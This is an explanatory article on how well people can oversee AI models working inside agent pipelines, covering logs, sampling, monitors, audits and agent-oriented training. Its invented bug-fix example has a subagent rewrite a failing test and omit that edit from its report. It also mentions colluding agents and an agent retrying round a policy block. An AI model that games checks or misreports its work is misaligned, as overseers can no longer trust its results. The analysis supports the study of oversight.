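# Human oversight of AI models that work mainly inside automated agent pipelines

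## How a model comes to work for software instead of people

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to follow what the system does, judge it, and intervene or reverse it. In chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person often oversees the language model simply by reading its reply and deciding what to do with it. Companies also run these models inside other software, where one program assembles the model's input and another acts on its output. A person may read the end result or nothing at all. Such software is an *agent pipeline*, in which one or more models that can take actions receive input from programs or from each other and pass their output on, with people involved at few points or none. How well people can oversee a model in a pipeline depends on which records the pipeline leaves and whether anybody reads them.

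### From a single reply to a loop

In a chat exchange, the model receives the conversation so far and writes one reply. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast the basic chatbot, which gives a single output per query, with the agent, which carries out many steps without direct human involvement. An *agent* is an AI model that has tools and runs in a loop, so it can take actions towards a goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that the word has no agreed definition and uses the possession of tools as its test. The company's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a workflow if programmers have fixed the path in code. A fixed path lets a person know in advance which steps will occur, but in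 both cases a program stands between the model and the person.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the *harness*, supplies the instructions, tools and memory and keeps the loop going. It adds the person's request to a longer text and sends that text to the model. The model responds either with a message for the person or with a *tool call*, a structured request for other software to do something, such as open a file or run a command. If the model makes a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, which returns control to the person. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point.

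The harness puts the person's own sentence last in the text it first assembles, after the standing instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules and a note on the agent's working folder. The main product is often the code that the agent wrote or edited. It is usually not the closing message, which may report only that a certain file now exists.

### One bug fix from start to finish

In an invented example, a manager at an online shop notices that some invoices show the wrong total. The shop subscribes to a bug-fixing service run by a small software company. The company has no model of its own, so its harness sends requests over the internet to a large developer's model. The manager types, "Some invoices have the wrong total. Please find the cause and fix it."

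The model that receives this request acts as the *orchestrator*, dividing the task and delegating each part to a model called a *subagent*. Anthropic gives changes to several code files as a typical use, because nobody can say beforehand how many files will need changing. IBM, which sells such systems, adds two practical reasons in its IBM Think article *When one AI model isn’t enough*: several agents can work at the same time, if the task allows it, and each has less to hold in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

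Here the orchestrator uses four subagents. One searches the shop's code for the part that computes totals (31 model calls), while another tries to reproduce the fault (22 calls). A repair subagent then changes the code (35 calls), and a test subagent runs the shop's automatic tests (20 calls). The orchestrator itself makes 12 calls, for a total of 120.

None of the four receives the manager's message. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, written for programmers who build on Claude, describes a set-up in which a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation and works from a prompt that the parent writes. The subagent's tool calls and their results stay inside it. Only its final message returns to the parent, which may condense it further before a person reads it.

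Now suppose the repair subagent finds a rounding error and corrects it. One of the shop's old tests would now fail, because it checks that the software subtracts discounts before it adds tax. The subagent notes in its *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes for itself while it works, that the test looks out of date. It then rewrites the test to match the new code, but its final message mentions only the rounding error. The test subagent correctly reports that all tests pass. The manager reads, "The wrong totals came from a rounding error. I have fixed it, and all tests pass."

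| Step | What the record holds | Who could read it | Which person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager sends the request | Her sentence, plus the instructions and tool list that the harness adds | The service company; the model's developer, if it keeps the data | The manager, her own sentence only |
| The orchestrator delegates | Four prompts in the orchestrator's wording | The same two companies | Nobody |
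| Two subagents search the code and reproduce the fault (53 calls) | The files they opened, the commands they ran and the results | The same two companies | Nobody |
| The repair subagent edits the code and the old test (35 calls) | Both edits, and the chain of thought | The same two companies, though the service company may get only a summary of the chain of thought | Nobody |
| The test subagent runs the tests (20 calls) | The test output | The same two companies | Nobody |
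| The subagents report back | Four final messages | The same two companies | Nobody; they go to the orchestrator |
| The orchestrator answers | Two sentences | The manager and both companies | The manager |
| The new code goes into use | The changed files, including the rewritten test | Programmers at the shop | Nobody, until a programmer next opens them |

The entry about the chain of thought follows the practice in Codex. Bolin shows that the Codex harness receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

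A *trajectory*, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of one agent run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and output. The bug fix produces five trajectories, one for the orchestrator and one for each subagent, and the rewritten test appears in the repair subagent's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The manager sees only the last message of one of the five trajectories, and she can't check the outcome unless she reads code.

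Trajectories also expire. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. If the bug-fixing service kept that setting and no one noticed the tax error until the end of the quarter, the edited test would still be in the shop's code, but the subagent's stated reason for editing it could be gone.

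### Who sees which part

The *user* is the person who sets the task, and the product's design determines how much she can see. Claude Code shows its user the tree of subagents in a panel, and when a subagent needs permission for a tool call, the request appears in the user's main session. Anthropic still cautions that a subagent may have read files, web pages or command output that the user never reviewed. The manager in the example has a text box and a summary. A full view would give her a great deal to read. Mitchell and colleagues list material relevant to an overseer, including the model's reasoning, the tools it selects and what it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. The agent generates all of this quickly, and it is scattered across components that can change or disappear.

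The company that runs the pipeline is a separate party from the user, who may never learn its name. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes the two as "operators and users". The company can see the most of the bug fix, because it controls the harness and can log every tool call and result. In Anthropic's toolkit, each message from inside a subagent also carries a marker that ties it to the call that started the subagent, but a programmer has to write code that uses the marker. Most of the sample programs in the manual print only the final result, and Anthropic describes a separate check for finding out whether any delegation took place. Ready-made frameworks for building agents can also hide the underlying prompts and responses, a drawback Anthropic mentions when it advises programmers to start without one. On the other hand, Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony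 Brook University, told IBM Think that dividing roles among agents makes failures easier to analyse, which helps whoever has the logs and reads them.

The model's *developer* has a broad but fragmentary view. When Anthropic studied agent use in late 2025 and early 2026, it had requests from thousands of customers but no reliable way to group them into sessions. A single request can contain a long history, because a harness such as Codex resends the earlier steps each time, but the bug fix would still arrive as five histories with no reliable sign that they belong to one task. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. Privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they had Claude classify it, and their method excluded any kind of task that only a few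 customers performed. A developer can see more when it also runs the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions from start to finish. Some of OpenAI's customers, by contrast, choose Zero Data Retention, under which, Bolin writes, OpenAI keeps a customer's decryption key but not the customer's data. OpenAI therefore has no stored trajectories to review for those customers.

*Outsiders*, such as researchers, journalists, regulators and the general public, can see the least. They can question a model themselves if it is open to the public, and sometimes they can read the harness, as with Codex, whose source code OpenAI publishes. From the code they can learn how the harness would handle a tool call, but not which calls a model made inside another company. Anthropic describes its own usage data as a view that is hard to get from outside. An *audit* is a systematic examination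 of a model or its records by someone other than the person using it, and an outside auditor of the bug fix would need the service company or the developer to open its files. Chat gives the public an easy substitute for an audit, because a person who receives an alarming reply can post a screenshot of it, but the manager in the bug fix case received nothing alarming.

When a developer uses a model within its own company, which is called *internal deployment*, the user, the operator and the developer all belong to one organisation. That organisation may see every run in full, while outsiders depend on what it chooses or is required to publish.

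### Three claims to keep apart

People who worry that models are disappearing into pipelines may mean any of three things. The first is that the developer optimised the model for software callers, perhaps through *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards the model for completing a task, usually as judged by a program that checks the result. An *agent-oriented model* is one that its developer trained or recommends mainly for use in agents rather than conversation. The second is that the model does most of its work in pipelines, whatever its developer intended. The third is that people are less able to observe the model as a result.

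Evidence about how a model was trained does not settle how it is used, or the reverse. Anthropic lets a programmer assign its general models, Sonnet, Opus or Haiku, to a subagent by changing one word in a settings field, so a general model could be used mostly in pipelines without any change to its training. The message format also allows a company to connect an agent-oriented model to a chat product, where people would read every reply, because a model receives a person's message as one item in a list whether a chat window or a harness sent it. How often companies do this is a separate, empirical question.

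The claim about visibility needs separate evidence, and it may be true for some observers but not others. A trajectory of 35 calls shows far more about how a model behaves than a chat reply does, so the company that runs the bug-fixing service could know the model better than any chat user, provided that somebody there reads the logs. The manager knows less than she would if she had worked through the fault with the model in conversation. Outsiders cannot read other people's private chats either, so what they learn about the model in a pipeline should be compared with what chat users notice and pass on.

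Anthropic points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. What people can see of an agent also depends on both. If the bug-fixing service had listed every edited file under its summary, the manager could have asked about the edited test, even with the same model making the same 120 calls.

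## The arguments for and against a loss of oversight

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect both less and more oversight of agents. With no person in the loop, an agent could take several consequential actions before anybody noticed. But agents might also be easier to monitor than people, because most run through a deployer (the company that operates a model and serves it to users), which can see their inputs and outputs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also finds that many features of agents hinder visibility while others can increase it.

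### Observers who happen to notice

Ordinary users discover many faults by running into them. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected cases in which users found faults that professional testers had missed. Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but users still found that it favoured white faces and cropped out Black ones. Another company's team spent months looking for racial and gender bias in an image-captioning system, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Users bring backgrounds and purposes that a test team may not have thought of.

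The argument for a loss of oversight adds the premises that few or no people see a pipeline's intermediate output and that nobody replaces the users who would have noticed a fault. Kwon and Casper (2026) come close to making this argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They write that the public learns about released systems from user reports, researchers, the press and competitors, and that internal deployment produces no such signals. However, they are discussing developers' use of their own models. A pipeline that serves outside customers loses less oversight, because the customers at least see the result.

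Chat's advantage here is the size of its audience. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in 2025. Suppose each of them had one conversation a week, and a fault appeared in one conversation in 100,000. Then 5,000 people would encounter the fault every week. If only one in a thousand of them recognised and posted it, there would still be about five public reports a week.

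Users sometimes like a model's faults. OpenAI found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the few users who tried its overly flattering GPT‑4o update before release seemed to like it. Reports of faults can also fail to reach the right people. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* describes people who find a flaw and email a single company or post on social media, because AI has little infrastructure for reporting flaws.

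The cases that Shen and colleagues collected also suggest that people can notice possible faults in a system without conversing with it, as they did with Twitter's cropping software. Booking.com users grew suspicious because its ratings did not match their expectations, and small business owners on Yelp jointly investigated whether the site was biased against firms that did not advertise there. In each case many people saw the output and could compare what they had seen. Job applicants whom an agent rejects could do the same if they found each other, but the shop manager in the bug-fix example has nobody to compare with. The argument would be much weaker if developers found most faults in chat models through their own tests, before any user complained. It would also weaken if people affected by pipelines reported faults about as often as chat users do.

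### Training without a human reader

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that earlier chat models had an incentive to produce readable text because developers trained them almost entirely on text that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only results, so they conclude that it "might no longer incentivise legibility", particularly if developers scale it up. They cite earlier experiments in which outcome-based rewards led language models to drift away from readable English.

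This gives a model no reason to keep its text readable, which is a weaker pressure than a reason to make it unreadable. Korbak and colleagues also give two reasons the text might stay readable. Models learn ordinary language from human writing first and tend to keep using it. On hard tasks, a model with the usual Transformer architecture also has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear there. Human readers can even make oversight harder, because if developers reward a chain of thought for looking safe, it may become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Training only on outcomes avoids that direct pressure.

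The argument also applies to more than agent-oriented models, because developers use outcome-based training for reasoning models in general, including those that people chat with. If the argument is right, a loss of oversight should occur wherever this kind of training dominates.

Korbak and colleagues propose checking this by having a second model rate how clear the reasoning is, altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and counting how often a *monitor*, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases, catches an agent misbehaving. If these measures held steady while developers greatly increased outcome-based training, the argument would fail. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that poorly specified rewards make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, while *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026)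 reports that further training can restore much of its usefulness. If such training works on commercial models, whether their reasoning stays readable will depend largely on whether developers choose to train for it.

### Tests designed for conversation

Safety tests mostly measure what a model writes in reply to a prompt, but an agent acts through tool calls. A model that behaves well in text may not behave well when it calls tools, so it could pass its tests and then misbehave in a pipeline. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, conclude that text-only tests are not enough to judge agents, and cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, the great majority of which looked at text. Chan and colleagues add that tests before release cannot account for the tools and instructions that deployers and users add later. Testing agents properly is also expensive, and Mitchell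 and colleagues think most deployers cannot afford to cover multi-step behaviour reliably.

The worry would be misplaced if models' scores on chat tests reliably predicted how they behaved with tools. Even if they don't, the problem is with the tests rather than with pipelines themselves, and a developer can fix much of it by testing the model with tools.

### How many runs people would have to read

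The argument from volume has two premises: agents produce records faster than people can read them, and serious faults are rare. Someone who reads only as many records as is practical will therefore probably miss a given fault. Mitchell and colleagues state the first premise, and even researchers with modest collections encounter the problem it describes. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that close reading did not scale to its 408 runs.

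The second premise needs some arithmetic. Suppose a fault occurs in a share f of independent runs, and somebody reads n of them at random. One run is free of the fault with probability 1 − f, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 in 100,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of finding at least one case. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read about 3/f runs, or 300,000, so that (1 − f)^n, the chance of finding none in n runs, falls to 0.05. At five minutes per run, the reading would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

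Five minutes is also a low estimate of the time needed to review a run. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that 3,973 runs by coding agents averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters each. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 34 hours to read one in full. But a fault that occurs in 1 run in 100 can be found with the same confidence by reviewing only about 300 runs, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Volume is an obstacle to finding rare faults, so evidence that most serious faults are common would weaken the argument.

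The formula also assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight. If readers recognise it only a share d of the time, f becomes d × f, so a reader who misses half the faults needs twice as many runs. A small experiment by Jyu and colleagues shows how low d might be. Five people searched sets of 25 runs for particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 2 of 25 answers right with an ordinary command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the researchers' graphical one. The gap could well be smaller in practice, because everyone used the graphical viewer second and the tasks may have favoured visual search. Finding a repeated command also differs from recognising a fault. Still, a reader who recognised 8% of faults, the same rate as the command-line score, would need 3.7 million runs.

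No amount of reading helps when d is zero. A reader who does not know how the shop calculates tax would approve the rewritten test every time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating d by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Choosing runs by risk can eliminate most of the reading. If a share s of the runs contains a share c of the faults, the fault rate among those runs is f × c/s, where f is the rate among all runs. Suppose that runs in which an agent edits a test make up 2% of the total but contain 80% of the faults. The fault rate among them is 1 in 2,500, and reading 7,500 of them is enough. However, nobody then reads the runs with the other 20% of the faults. If the chosen category contains a smaller share of the faults than of the runs, targeting does worse than random reading. A sensible reviewer would therefore still read some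 runs at random.

| A fault in 1 of 100,000 runs | Runs to read for a 95% chance | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, reader recognises every fault | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| Random sample, reader recognises half | 600,000 | 50,000 |
| Random sample, reader recognises 8% | 3.7 million | 310,000 |
| Sample from the risky 2%, reader recognises every fault | 7,500 | 625 |
| Fault visible only when the reader has both runs of a pair (50 pairs among 10 million runs) | 2.4 million | 200,000 |

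The last row covers faults that cannot be seen in any single run. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that collude to set high prices, where each agent's behaviour may look harmless by itself. Suppose that 10 million runs include 50 pairs of colluding runs. A random sample of 300,000 runs, or 3%, has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance (0.03 × 0.03) of containing both runs in a given pair. The chance that it contains at least one complete pair is around 4%, and the reader must still notice that the two records belong together. Sampling whole tasks keeps related runs together when they come from one task, like the five trajectories in the bug fix, but it does not help when two companies hold one record each.

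Some faults show up only when many decisions are examined together. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens and hires job candidates for years with a bias of this kind. If it rejected 52% of one group and 50% of an equally qualified group, no single record would look wrong. An analyst would need about 9,800 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A person reading one record at a time would probably never see the bias, but a program that counts decisions could find it in seconds.

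### Software as the reader

If software can go through every record, the limits on human reading matter much less. Chan and colleagues expected real-time monitoring to be automated for this reason, and researchers have since built tools to do it. *Taxi* (2026) presents a cheaper way to make judgements about large collections of runs. Its targets include recurring "soft failures", which are undetected mistakes or wasted computation. *Transect* (2026) describes scanners for the logs of long agent tests.

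How much human work remains depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of the same 10 million runs are faulty on their own, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound runs. People would then need some 8,300 hours to check everything it flagged, including about 100,000 false alarms. Checking a random sample of 300,000 runs would take three times as long and find only about three faulty runs. So a monitor can be a large improvement over random sampling even if almost all its alarms are false. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the checking would take about 830 hours.

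The argument holds only if the monitor can access the records and detect the relevant faults, and somebody acts on its alarms. Chan and colleagues raise doubts about the first two conditions. Some cloud providers offer business customers contracts without stored logs, although real-time checks for abuse may continue. Users who run a downloaded model themselves may bypass the deployer altogether. Real-time monitors can catch only what they can identify immediately, so they are best suited to clear rules. If the monitor is itself a model, people also need a reason to trust it, and *FormalJudge* (2026) says that a reliable oversight agent is difficult to identify.

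Companies may also not use monitoring software. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an online forum post based on public materials, raises the concern that AI companies left their internal use largely unmonitored. Companies could respond by publishing what share of runs their monitors cover and how many planted faults the monitors catch. A low figure for either would be strong evidence against the idea that software makes up for the lack of human readers.

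### What the records contain

A monitor can use only what the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, has saved. The argument that pipelines make oversight easier is that tool calls are already structured, so software can check each one against a rule. Chat transcripts are less complete in one respect, because when a person follows a chatbot's bad advice, the transcript contains the advice but not what the person did.

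Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that, to support an audit, a record must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has since altered the evidence. They say people cannot answer such questions with confidence in most deployed systems, because the logs often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

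Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first version of the email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with this log cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy. They also prove that if a rule depends on information that the log omits at every relevant step, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if an agent must have a person's approval before it uses a certain tool, and the log has no field for approvals, no number of entries will show whether the agent followed the rule.

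In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is not obviously the obstacle to better records. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in this way. The examples in their position paper don't establish how often real audits fail because a field is missing from the records. The argument from machine-readable records would be much weaker if auditors regularly found that they couldn't tell from companies' actual logs whether simple rules had been followed.

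A good record also allows reviewers to replay a run by stepping through it afterwards. Chan and colleagues expected logs to help investigators trace the causes of harm, but *Transect* notes that reviewers can inspect only what the source records hold. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for replay, because the model may act differently and the files or websites it used may have changed. If investigators with complete records still could not agree on why an agent had failed, replay would be much less useful than its supporters hope.

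Replay also comes too late for people to intervene, which is one part of oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, observes that if an agent takes an irreversible action before asking, the person has been notified but has no control. It recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can recover.

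### Narrow tasks and separate roles

Many steps in a pipeline have a definite purpose, and a program can check whether the agent achieved it, which isn't possible for a conversation about whether to change careers. Optimists therefore conclude that people can oversee a pipeline by its results without reading every step. *FormalJudge* develops a version of this idea by breaking an agent's run into small factual claims and having a solver, a program that works out logical consequences, check them against formal requirements. The difficulty is translating a plain-language request into those requirements, which, according to the same paper, no algorithm can do correctly in every case.

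An agent may also be able to change the check, as the repair subagent did in the bug fix. The useful measurement would be how often experts find serious faults in runs that passed every automatic check. If they found them often, the narrowness of the tasks would give little reassurance.

Balasubramanian argues in IBM Think that separate roles make failures easier to analyse. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have long built complex systems from small parts that each do one thing. If the shop discovered that a test had changed, an investigator could go straight to the repair subagent's 35 calls and ignore the other 85.

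Some faults, however, arise between the parts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that interactions between planning, executing and evaluating roles can hide critical information before anyone sees an output, and that failures occur when one agent does not pass on what another needs. In the bug fix, for example, the repair subagent's closing message did not mention the edited test. Nian and colleagues describe a similar break in responsibility, in which one agent delegates to another, which calls an outside service, and the log records the call but not the delegation that led to it.

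Researchers could test this by planting the same fault in single-agent and multi-agent versions of a pipeline and timing how long investigators take to find the cause. If Balasubramanian is right, investigators should find it sooner in the multi-agent version, at least when the fault lies inside one agent's work. If the fault lies in a handoff between agents, the result would probably depend on whether the logs link each subagent's run to the request that started it.

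## What developers say about models built for agents

Several of the arguments about oversight depend on what developers reward during training. The main public evidence is developers' announcements and technical reports, which contain both advice on using the models and information about how they were trained. Advice to use a model for subagents shows how the developer wants customers to use it. Descriptions of the training tasks and rewards help explain why the model behaves as it does, and only this information supports the claim that a developer optimised a model to be called by other software.

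### From answering people to serving software

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave an early description of the change in his letter *From Optimizing for People to Optimizing for Machines*. He wrote it soon after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer with mouse clicks and keystrokes. After ChatGPT's success, Ng wrote, developers mostly tuned their models to answer people's questions and follow their instructions. A model that software calls again and again needs other abilities, such as checking its own output, using tools, writing plans and working with other agents.

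Tool use shows how this happened. Before models had built-in support for it, programmers described the available functions in a long prompt, had the model write its request as ordinary text, and wrote a separate program to extract the request. Tool calls became much more reliable when GPT-4 and later models supported them directly. By Ng's account, most programmers were still getting agent behaviour through prompts, and a few with very valuable applications *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further) on their own functions. When many programmers wanted the same ability, the large developers built it in.

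Ng wrote that developers were "also" optimising models for agents, so he was describing new skills in models people already chatted with. He expected the reasoning of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to help agents even more than it helped consumers. In his letter, he reported the trend as an informed observer and gave no training data to show how far it had gone.

### Nvidia's case for small specialists

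In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip company Nvidia, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that much agent work doesn't need a conversational model at all, because most subtasks are "repetitive, scoped, and non-conversational". They define a small model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one user's agents. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

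They reason that a harness uses detailed prompts and strict output formats to confine a model to a small part of what it can do. A small model fine-tuned on that part alone should be good enough, and it should make fewer of the formatting mistakes that break the program reading its output. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters also takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Since a harness can send each call to a different model, a company could keep a large model for planning and conversation and use small ones for the rest.

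Belcak and colleagues also explain how a company can make the switch. It logs every model call except those that interact directly with people, removes sensitive data and sorts the calls into recurring tasks. It then fine-tunes a small model for each task, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. If a company did this, the last stage of its small models' training would consist entirely of exchanges between programs. Chat users would never use these models directly, and outsiders would probably not know they existed.

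The paper examines three open-source agents and estimates that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots. These estimates are judgements based on what each agent uses a model for. The case studies did not test them by having small models take over the calls.

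The authors discuss the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that agents break work into pieces so simple that the advantage hardly matters. Whether that holds depends on how well the orchestrator divides the work. In the invoice example, the repair subagent had a narrow job, but to do it safely it needed to know why the shop subtracts discounts before adding tax. The authors also discuss a second objection, that large shared data centres make big models cheap anyway, and consider the question open.

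Nvidia sells hardware for running models, and some of the models and software that the paper cites in its favour are Nvidia's own. Nvidia's web page for the paper says the views are the authors' and not necessarily their employers'. The paper is also mostly a forecast, which is a bigger limitation. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that new agents kept using large general models, partly because companies had already invested heavily in the data centres that serve them. People also chat with small models, so a small model isn't necessarily an agent-oriented one.

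### What OpenAI recommends for agents

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized" for agentic software engineering. OpenAI trained it on tasks such as building whole projects, debugging, reorganising large codebases and reviewing other people's changes. It recommended the model "only for agentic coding tasks" in Codex or similar environments, and contrasted it with the general-purpose GPT-5. During testing, the model worked alone for more than seven hours at a time. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5-Codex*, lists the same input price as GPT-5, so price gave customers no reason to choose one over the other.

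Here the advice and the disclosed training match, so GPT-5-Codex is a clear case of an agent-oriented model. But OpenAI also expected people to work with it closely, and described it as equally good at quick interactive sessions. On the 10% of OpenAI employees' requests that needed the least output, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than GPT-5, so someone waiting at a terminal gets a response sooner. Experienced engineers judged whether its review comments were correct and important, and people rated the mobile websites it made. OpenAI also advised programmers to review the agent's work before using it. The announcement lists the training tasks but not what earned a reward.

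OpenAI was more explicit about delegation when it released two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, in March 2026. It recommended nano for classifying, extracting and ranking data, and for coding subagents that handle simple supporting tasks. In its example for mini, the larger GPT-5.4 plans, coordinates and makes the final judgement, while mini subagents search code, review a large file or process documents in parallel. The reference page *GPT-5.4 mini* mentions subagents in its one-line description of the model.

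This arrangement saves money. Suppose each of the 120 calls in the invoice repair used 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At OpenAI's launch prices, ignoring discounts for repeated input, the whole job would cost $6.90 on GPT-5.4. Keeping the orchestrator's 12 calls on GPT-5.4 and sending the other 108 to mini would reduce the cost to about $2.55, or about $1.19 with nano. A service company therefore has a financial reason to send 90% of the calls to a model that the shop manager never hears of.

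Nano was available only through the *API*, which other companies' programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Mini was also available in ChatGPT, where free users could select it through the "Thinking" option and other users got it when they reached their limit on the larger model. People may also have read nano's replies, because other companies could use it in their own chatbots.

On training, OpenAI says in the announcement only that it built the two models for work where speed matters. One of its examples is a coding assistant that has to feel responsive, which implies that a person is using it. The announcement does not show whether OpenAI trained nano differently from mini.

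### How training for agents works

To train a chat model on human preferences, developers usually ask people which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developers reward the chat model for replies that the second model rates highly. The reward is therefore based entirely on what readers think of the text.

Among these models, Kimi K2 has the most detailed public account of the alternative. It is an *open-weight* model, meaning its developer, Moonshot AI, published the trained parameters for anyone to run. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model designed to extend what agents can do. The team first collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and generated over 20,000 artificial ones for fields such as financial trading and robot control. They then created thousands of agents, each with its own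 instructions and selection of tools, and gave them tasks, each with a rubric listing what would count as success.

In the next stage, a language model played the user, with an invented personality and writing style. A simulator stood in for the tools, tracked what each call changed, and sometimes returned an error or a partial failure. A judge model checked each trajectory against its rubric, and Kimi K2 trained only on the successful ones.

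*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source models, describes a newer version of the same idea. Its pipeline starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with tasks that software can check for completion. It maps which tools need another tool's output and bases each task on a path through that map, so no task can require a tool that doesn't exist. The developers also generated workplace requests from O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks, to make some of the practice resemble paid work.

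Simulated tools can behave unrealistically, so for programming Kimi Team also used *sandboxes*, isolated environments in which the model's code really runs. They took bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub and paired them with tests. The system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the commentator codepointer, gives a figure of 51 million sandboxes for the agent training of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3. This is probably a total rather than the number running at once, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

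Reinforcement learning then turns the test results into changes in the model. For each task x, the model makes K attempts, y₁ to y_K, and each attempt receives a reward r. Training tries to make the following quantity small, averaged over the attempts and over many tasks:

(r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log [π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x)])²

Here r̄ is the average reward for the task, and π and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model give to an attempt. The number τ controls how far the new version may move from the old one. The expression is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((r − r̄)/τ), so training makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

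Suppose the repair subagent makes four attempts at the invoice bug. One fixes it properly, one rewrites the old test so that it passes, and two fail. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the checker uses the tests as the agent left them, the average reward is 0.5. With τ set to 1, training pushes both the proper fix and the rewritten test towards being about 1.65 times as likely as before, and the failures towards 0.61 times. A developer can prevent this by checking against a separate copy of the tests, but two proper fixes would still earn the same reward if one came with a clear explanation and the other with none.

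Agents also need long inputs, because the harness keeps adding results to the text. This affected Kimi K2's design as well as its training. Kimi Team gave the model 64 attention heads, the components that relate each part of a text to the others, rather than 128, and cited the needs of agents as a reason. In the team's experiments, doubling the number of heads lowered the measure of prediction error by 0.5% to 1.2%, but going from 64 to 128 would have increased the computation for a 128,000-token input by 83%. The developers accepted slightly worse predictions to avoid that extra computation, which is stronger evidence that they optimised the model for agents than a label saying so.

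The successor, Kimi K2.5, adds the ability to delegate work. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) presents Agent Swarm, a system in which the model divides a complex task into different kinds of subproblem and agents work on them at the same time.

### Which steps would affect a human reader

Much of this work probably wouldn't change how a model behaves towards people. Practice with simulated tools teaches it to write valid calls and recover from errors, and having fewer attention heads mainly saves computation. Test-based rewards could matter more if, as Korbak and colleagues suspect, rewarding only results removes the incentive to write readably. Delegation could also remove that incentive for messages between agents. If the reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeds, a subagent's report only has to be useful to the orchestrator, even if a person couldn't understand it.

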